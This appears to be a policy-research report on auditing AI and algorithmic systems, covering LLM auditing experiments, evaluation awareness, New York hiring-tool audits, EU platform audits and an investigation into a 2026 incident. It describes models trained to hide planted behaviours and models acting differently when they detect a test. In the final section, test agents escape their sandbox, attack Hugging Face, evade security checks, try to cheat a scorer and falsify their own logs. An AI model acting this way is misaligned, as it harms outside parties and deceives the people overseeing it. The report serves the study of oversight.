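Auditing games with human teams are expensive, and a team cannot repeat one after learning the answer. *AuditBench* uses a language model as the auditor instead. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama, including constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, and taught each model not to admit to its planted behaviour.

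The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The table shows some of the average success rates.

| Tools available to the automated auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation, including setting the system prompt | 35.5% |
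| Conversation plus writing the start of the model's replies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Conversation plus making the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Conversation plus making the model continue plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Conversation plus altering internal values to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are black-box methods, but they require more than an ordinary chat window. The auditor has to control the exact text that the model receives, including whose turn it is to speak. Even with that control, the three methods did no better than conversation without a helper model to produce many varied prompts. A law that grants only "black-box access" may therefore fail to give auditors useful control over the model's input.

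White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Altering internal values to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have, which sent the auditor after false leads.

One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of that model, the auditor discovered it in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, 8 with a tool that identifies topics in the model's internal values, and 15 by continuing plain text with a helper.

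Internal information may still be useful despite these results, because the auditor often used its tools badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation without a helper, the auditor never tried it. In another case, a white-box tool pointed to programming tests, which were directly related to the hidden fault, but the auditor kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger auditing models to narrow this gap.

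Internal evidence can also make a poor report look well supported. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write reports on 60 passages from AI policy documents. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5 on how well the text supported their claims. Reports based on extracts and notes from the passage scored 4.52, while those based on evidence from inside another small model scored 3.25, despite containing more than twice as many citations.

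Yoo then supplied internal evidence from the wrong case. In 39 of the 60 reports, the conclusions were still mostly right but the cited evidence was badly misused. Only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. Internal evidence had little chance to help in this task because the correct answer was in the passage. Even so, a reader could easily have mistaken these reports for thorough audits.

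The newer experiments qualify Casper and colleagues' argument. More access made better audits possible in several tasks, but auditors did not always know how to use it. Casper and colleagues also recommend that every audit report state what access the auditors had and which methods they used, and the experiments strongly support this.

### Trade secrets and secure access

Developers worry that deeper access could leak their weights, trade secrets or users' personal information. Leaks could also harm the public if criminals obtained a dangerous model. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over the AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Although Goyal and colleagues' experiments varied access to internal values, not source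 code, they suggest that testing outputs is often enough to detect fairness gaps but much less adequate for detecting manipulated answers.

Restricting auditors to black-box access does not remove the risk of leaks. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use ordinary queries to extract training data or to train a rival model on the answers. Offering more queries in place of internal access therefore also carries risk for the developer.

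Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard:

- Technical: the auditor's programs run on the developer's servers, so the weights never leave them. The auditor can first develop the tests on a mock model with mock data.
- Physical: auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities.
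- Legal: auditors sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

They argue that such safeguards could reduce the risk to about the level that developers already accept from their own employees. AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, who take valuable knowledge with them.

Deciding exactly what access to grant is harder, because sharing a small part of the weights may reveal little, while some calculations that use the weights could let an auditor reconstruct them. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests for access. Working inside the company may also make auditors less independent. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who see a great deal, with a larger number of outside auditors, who are more independent but see less.

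The results suggest a possible compromise. For detecting lies, most of the benefit came from one layer's internal values, so an auditor might not need the weights. Detecting manipulated answers also required the first layer, so the developer and the auditor would have to agree on the purpose of the audit before deciding what to share.

### Models that recognise a test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* states that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. Evaluation awareness undermines that guarantee. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Chinese AI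 models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

A model may consider that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, but if its behaviour does change, the error in the auditor's estimate can be large. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in response to 1% of real requests but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of the auditor's questions as tests. The auditor will then find dangerous advice in only 0.2% of answers. Asking more questions makes that estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 1%.

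Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal that it recognizes a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also examined values computed inside the model. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, these values linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

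Other experiments do measure an effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative because it comes from one task and a few days' work.

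The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared safety tests with similar situations in real use and found that all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its performance in opposite directions. An auditor therefore cannot correct test results by simply assuming that a model behaves worse once deployed.

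A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people unconnected with the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model appeared to believe that nothing was real.

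Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to deal with evaluation awareness. They could then alter the internal values linked to recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. But altering internal values can itself cause misleading behaviour, as the false confessions in *AuditBench* show. Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, avoids this problem but requires records that outsiders rarely have.

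### What small models and planted faults can show

Experiments with known faults let researchers count both missed faults and false alarms. They cannot do this when auditing a deployed model, because nobody has a complete list of its faults. A failed experiment also proves that a method can miss a fault even when auditors know there may be one.

The successful results are harder to generalise. Each classifier in Goyal and colleagues' first two tasks took only five numbers as input and had fewer than 900 weights. The largest probe for estimating fairness gaps had more than 200 times as many weights, and they trained it on 1,155 similar models with known fairness gaps. A regulator auditing a hiring tool has no such collection. The lie-detection task used much larger models, but the lies came from a benchmark rather than real conversations.

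A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than an accidental one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training leaves recognisable traces in a model, which may make their planted behaviours easier to detect. But in the sandbagging game, the models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it in writing, so the auditors could not detect it by reading the models' reasoning. That game also had only one team of auditors and ten models, including those in the practice round, which is too few to estimate how often such an audit would fail.

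An auditor's success can depend as much on how researchers planted a fault as on the fault itself. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% when models had learned their behaviours from documents describing them and had received the milder training against confession. For the same 14 behaviours, it was 22.2% when models had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger training. Nobody yet knows which method better resembles how faults arise in commercial models.

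## What checks of systems in public use have found

Researchers studying systems in public use can count how many companies published a legally required audit, repeat an official inspection, or compare two auditors' conclusions about one company, but they cannot count the faults that an audit missed. The best-documented case is New York City's Local Law 144, which has required yearly bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023.

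### Missing audits in New York

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search for the audits as a job seeker might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audits and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. Eleven employers had published both. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for warehouse or restaurant jobs. The students also missed at least two audits, which Wright and colleagues learned of by emailing the employers.

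These figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. The law covers only employers that let the tool's score dominate the decision, so two employers with identical software can have different duties, and an outsider cannot tell from a website whether an employer is covered. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues list seven such explanations and call the situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

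The compliance rate depends heavily on how many employers used a covered tool, which is unknown. Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York City, and 14 of those had posted an audit. If only covered employers post audits, the compliance rate would be about 50% if a tenth of the 267 used a covered tool, and about 10% if half of them did.

Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This is the most direct evidence that the law itself is at fault, because the law lets employers judge whether it covers them. But the group was small and chose to reply, and nobody checked the answers.

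The penalties also give an employer with a bad result little reason to publish it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, while published signs of discrimination could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit. One employer had removed its audit, which showed low results for two demographic groups, before the students began searching. The researchers could not find out why.

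A longer search found more audits but left the same uncertainty. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. More than 98% use software to manage applications, according to an industry survey, but much of that software may fall outside the law. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, but an employer that stops using a tool no longer needs to audit it.

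Connecticut has since passed a law with a broader test, covering tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). The law takes effect in October 2027 and may make it harder for employers to claim that they are exempt, but it requires only notices, not bias audits.

### How the city enforced its law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law in its first two years. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

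The 17 possible violations among the 32 companies concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives this breakdown on the blog of DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and could gain from stricter enforcement. One company may account for several possible violations, so the count does not mean that 17 companies broke the law. The companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the comparison left out employers that had published nothing.

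Even with these limits, the comparison is good evidence of weak enforcement, because two public bodies applied the same law to the same companies and one found far more problems. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

The department mostly waited for complaints and received hardly any. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide on a compliance website, reports two in two years. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's complaint line with 12 calls, of which three reached the right department. Operators sent eight callers to the state labor department and told one to complain to the employer. With only 12 calls, the true share of misdirected calls could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Even 43% would be serious, and would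 make the two complaints very weak evidence of how often employers break the law.

Wright and colleagues had attributed the reliance on complaints to the law, which they read as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's staff concluded that the department could look for violations without a complaint but rarely did. If the staff are right, part of what looked like a gap in the law was the department's failure to use powers it already had.

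The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more technical help. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a way of finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all 17 possible violations. Without this work, its claim about widespread violations is hard to test.

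New York City relies on self-reporting for its own software as well. In August, City & State (2026) reported on a state audit of how city agencies disclose the AI tools they use. The city's technology office responded that its latest yearly report had listed a record number of tools, but that number does not show how many the agencies left out.

### What the published audits measured

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, exactly the four-fifths level in the federal guidelines.

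In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the 116 audits in their larger collection. These results are compatible because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits. Wright and colleagues' 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had an independent 9-in-386 chance of being below 0.8, about half of all reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one. This is only a rough comparison, because ratios in the same report are not independent.

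All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined.

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of the people the tool had assessed. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing answers could matter. If *x* applicants did not state their group, and all of them might belong to the group in question, that group's true selection rate lies between:

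selected / (applied + x) and (selected + x) / (applied + x)

In the example, suppose the tool also assessed 50 people who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would be between 27% (40/150, if none were selected) and 60% (90/150, if all were). With the men's rate still at 50%, the women's impact ratio would be between 0.53 and 1.2, but the published ratio would still be 0.8.

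When Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is an extreme case because it assumes that everyone who left the question blank belonged to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants were distributed like the others, the figure was 28%. Both percentages show that a passing ratio is often weak evidence of fairness, but neither is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

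Some audits had little connection to the tool's real use. About three quarters of the reports used records of past applicants, and 16% used test data. At least one auditor used test scores from a random-number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 however the real tool behaves.

The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer's published audit may include little or none of that employer's data. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports that different employers had posted about tools from HireVue, a vendor of interview and assessment software. Pooling may explain this, but a reader could not tell whether it does. DCI Consulting conducted all the audits with duplicate results.

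Auditors calculated the ratio in different ways. The law requires them to divide by the highest group's rate, and a ratio calculated that way cannot exceed 1. But 54% of the audits reported a ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could be the comparison group.

Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a few of these problems to breaches of the law. Most can occur in an audit that follows the rules, so better enforcement would not fix them. The city could fix several by rewriting its rules, for example to require a version number for each tool and a central archive of audits, but the city cannot recover the race or sex of applicants who did not state it.

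### Audits of the largest platforms

The yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act are far more extensive than New York's, covering dozens of duties for each platform, including how it moderates content and recommends posts. The first 19 reports came out in late 2024, and Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, counted their conclusions. The table gives the counts for some platforms and the total, leaving out duties that did not apply.

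| Platform | In compliance | Partly compliant | Not compliant | No verdict because of an investigation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apple App Store | 77 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Facebook | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| AliExpress | 40 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Booking.com | 33 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 30 |
| All 19 platforms | 1,063 | 93 | 39 | 53 | 57 |

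In Zornetta's count, auditors reached a verdict on 1,195 duties and found full or basic compliance with 89% of them. Zornetta lists only 3% as "not compliant", whereas KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives 11% negative opinions for the same round. The two counts agree if Zornetta's 93 "partly compliant" duties are treated as negative along with the 39 "not compliant" ones, since the total of 132 is 11% of 1,195. This reading is also consistent with *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026), which states that every first-round report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions.

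Platforms did worse on some of the duties meant to inform the public. Twelve of the 19 fully met the basic duty to publish a transparency report, and ten sent their reasons for removing content to a public EU database as required. Few auditors compared the reports with the database, according to Zornetta, although this would have been a simple way to find inconsistencies.

In the second round, published in late 2025, 6% of the opinions on individual duties were negative, about half the share in the first round. KPMG, which audits some of the platforms, describes this as steady improvement, but the second round included four platforms that were not in the first. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any platform. That change may look larger than it was, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion per article of the law and KPMG counted that opinion for every duty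 in the article.

Better audit results do not necessarily mean that the platforms had become safer. The campaign group Liberties compared the platforms' own published assessments of the risks they create across the same two rounds, and found no meaningful change in how the platforms described and addressed threats to elections and public debate.

### When a platform changes its auditor

X provides the most useful comparison because two firms audited it in successive years. In the first round, FTI Consulting gave negative opinions on how X assessed and reduced the risks of its service. It found, for example, that X had not properly examined how its recommendation system contributed to those risks. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round.

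BDO gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. An industry group to which BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong had recommended that auditors often withhold a conclusion in such cases, because the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. KPMG counted no negative opinions on X's individual duties in the second round. X had rejected FTI's recommendations on risk, so the disappearance of the earlier negative opinions is not evidence that it had fixed the problems.

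X is one company, and its first auditor may have been wrong on some points. X also accounted for only 9 of the 132 first-round shortfalls, so its change of auditor explains little of the overall improvement. Still, X's case shows that a company can legally replace a critical auditor with one that withholds judgement on the disputed duties. AliExpress also changed firms, and Zornetta lists FTI as the author of AliExpress's December 2025 audit.

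In the first round, auditors withheld opinions on 53 duties, all at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that the law does not let auditors skip a duty just because a regulator is investigating it. FTI had audited X under the same law during an investigation, which shows that auditors could reach a conclusion. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice, so enforcement is also partly at fault.

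The Commission acts on its own findings, but slowly. By January 2026 it had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. Three of the investigations had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a €120 million fine. The Commission fined X in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties, two years after opening proceedings against it.

### Why the platform audits were shallow

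Zornetta attributes much of the weakness to a lack of standards. The EU's audit rules require "reasonable assurance", meaning the auditor must be confident enough to state that the information is materially correct. But the rules do not specify what evidence would justify such confidence about a complex algorithm, so each firm had to decide for itself, and the results are hard to compare.

Holznagel puts more of the blame on the auditors. In its audit of Facebook, EY used the law's wording as its criterion and, where that was vague, often added Meta's definition. For example, Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as handling them within 72 hours. An auditor who accepts such a definition checks whether the company follows its own rule, but not whether the rule satisfies the law. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated that they gave no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring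 of the platforms' algorithms.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, consider the audit methods themselves unsuitable. Accountants developed them to check records and procedures that change little from day to day, whereas recommendation systems keep learning from new data. The researchers compared how auditors had tested compliance with three kinds of duty at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found that the depth of testing varied widely.

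One of those duties is a ban on using personal profiles to target advertisements at users whom the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Meta and YouTube both passed their audits on this duty. Meta's auditors accepted the ages that users had stated. YouTube's auditors wrote that the platform distinguished minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but the public report gives no accuracy figures and does not describe the test.

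The auditors also tested whether users could change how a platform recommends content. At Facebook and Instagram, they confirmed that the setting existed and was easy to reach. At YouTube, they compared recommendations before and after changing it. KPMG, which audited TikTok, said it lacked the evidence to tell whether the setting had worked throughout the year. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while other platforms passed with weaker evidence. The platforms' grades therefore partly reflect how candid their auditors were.

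Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential versions may describe more testing. Their evidence still supports criticizing the auditors' methods, because the audits differed even though they were done under the same law. The contrast between FTI and the other firms supports Holznagel's view that auditors could have done more with the existing rules. It does not refute Zornetta, because clearer standards would have made it harder for the other firms to do so little.

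Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. They cite a study that used simulated TikTok accounts, none of which had ever posted a comment. For 34% of the videos it showed these accounts, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos". An ordinary user would struggle to prove such an explanation false, but the researchers knew everything the accounts had done. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations to understand its algorithm would have been misled.

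### What model developers disclose

Fewer studies compare what developers of general-purpose models publish. The broadest is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have produced since 2023. It scores companies out of 100, with one point for each item they disclose about how they build their main model, what it can do and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and the other 12 averaged about 36.

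The average score on the transparency index had been 58 in 2024, and Stanford's announcement had the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The scores do not show how much companies' behaviour changed, because the index changed too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced some items and made others harder to satisfy, so a company that published the same information in both years could have lost points. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time.

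The scores also depend partly on who prepared each company's report. For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), researchers asked 23 companies to take part. Seven prepared their own reports: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. A company that prepares its own report can add facts it had never published. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all prepared their own, though they may also be more open.

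The 2025 index is a useful baseline but a poor test of whether disclosure laws work. It shows how little many developers disclosed when few laws required them to. The companies and researchers prepared the reports in May and June 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied and before California passed SB 53. The models they covered, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are now several generations old.

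The index also differs from the law because it scores public disclosure, while EU law does not require developers to publish most of their technical documentation. A developer can therefore comply fully and still score badly. A high score shows that a company disclosed a lot, but not that the disclosures were true.

### Systems that changed between checks

A published audit is of limited use if readers cannot tell which system it describes. Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare New York audits of the same tool from 2023 and 2024. They often could not tell whether results differed because of a new version of the tool, different applicants or a different choice of data, because the reports lacked version numbers. Some 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 audits.

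The platforms also changed quickly. Solarova and colleagues studied a TikTok feature that explained the app's recommendations, but it was gone by the time they wrote their paper.

For language models, the evidence comes mainly from researchers who sent the same questions to a service repeatedly or compared it with a genuine copy of the model. Facchini's repeated audit and Abraham and Bucknall's history of deepseek-chat, both described earlier, covered services that changed while keeping the same name. The deepseek-chat releases were documented, so they are evidence of rapid change but not of concealment.

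The evidence that services differ from the advertised model is stronger for companies that host other developers' models. In the summer of 2024, Model Equality Testing checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed in pattern from those produced by the weights Meta had released. The test detects a difference but not its cause. A host may have compressed the model to save money, changed a setting or made a mistake, so the result does not show that all eleven were dishonest.

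A customer of any of those eleven services would still have received a model that behaved differently from the one Meta released and tested. The researchers could discover this only because Meta publishes Llama's weights. The lack of similar findings about closed models is therefore not evidence that their developers' services match what they advertise more closely.

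## What investigators and professional auditors report

In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software to carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI would score their test so that they could cheat on it.

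OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, and their report describes in unusual detail what an inquiry inside an AI company can and cannot establish. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the test.

### The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry

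Two of the three investigators came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence.

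They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour.

The agreement left out the questions that matter most for judging OpenAI: whether its safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, and how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The investigators also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

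OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model, because OpenAI had encrypted it and, according to the company, had cut off its own researchers too. They could therefore read what that model had done but could not rerun the situation with one detail changed to find what caused the behaviour.

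OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of its scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. One of the noted removals concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase other passages.

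### How the findings changed between visits

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, records of an agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200, along with all the entries on the main message board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

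On the second visit they tested how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random from the message board and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and they could match only three of these to an agent. If the transcripts had been complete, they should have been able to match nearly all fifteen. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six.

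Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, since finding six of them is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 16% to 68%. OpenAI then repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and could trace 25% of them, which confirmed that most of the relevant activity was missing.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators repeated their test and estimated that these agents had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because some transcripts had gaps, the investigators estimated that they had covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. They did not learn until this visit that agents had successfully falsified some of their own records.

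Other auditors could use the same test, because it compares two sets of evidence instead of relying on a company's assurance that one of them is complete. But it cannot detect activity that is missing from both. OpenAI supplied both sets, and the investigators had only its assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction.

### Falsified records and unreliable analysts

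At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". The falsified entries that investigators found were all small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out more careful falsifications, which would be harder to detect.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But a falsified log misleads an auditor either way, so auditors who rely on logs need to know whether the system under investigation could have altered them.

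The amount of evidence was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if the average had been one million tokens, 1,300 transcripts would contain roughly a billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to finish.

The investigators therefore left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered some of the attacking agents. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. It missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the agents' point of view. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

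METR could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled the investigators, although the investigators noticed no such case. Using another developer's model would have reduced this risk, but it might have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. Without AI, the investigators could not have covered so much material in six days.

### What OpenAI reported about itself

OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR. Its account begins in May and includes several warnings that came before the attack:

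- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal system, and took it offline. Hacking tests resumed two days later.
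- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity again. The next day it connected this to the attack and informed Hugging Face.

OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first of these warnings to recognise what was happening. Hugging Face had already discovered the break-in and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It explains that the leaders responsible for incidents did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

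The independent inquiry did not check this timeline. METR and Redwood Research did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI hired its own outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly discussed OpenAI's "organizational failures". The terms of the inquiry support this criticism. The inquiry explains the agents' behaviour in detail, but the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of what the company knew and when. That account is also incomplete, as OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents, which Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging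 Face*.

A company can influence an inquiry without removing anything from the report. METR's investigators wrote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations.

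But OpenAI also extended the inquiry twice and handed over evidence that made the incident look worse. If it had kept to the original two days, the public might never have learned about the falsified records.

### Why California did not require a report

An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Only one of the law's four kinds of incident, a model deceiving its developer, might have applied, because nobody had reported an injury, a death or catastrophic harm.

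KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. But the wording that the California Assembly quotes excludes deception only during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. METR found that agents often reasoned about how to evade automated security checks, including OpenAI's. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion did not apply, but would still have to show that the deception revealed a higher risk of catastrophe.

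The hearing also took place five days before the third visit, when the investigators learned of the falsified records, so the state gave its view before the strongest published evidence of deception was available. That evidence might not have changed the state's answer, because the agents were trying to deceive a scorer and the law refers to deceiving the developer.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is reasonable, but it makes the state depend on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI disclosed this attack voluntarily, and California's Attorney General then announced an investigation. KQED notes that other developers' silence did not prove they had had no such incidents.

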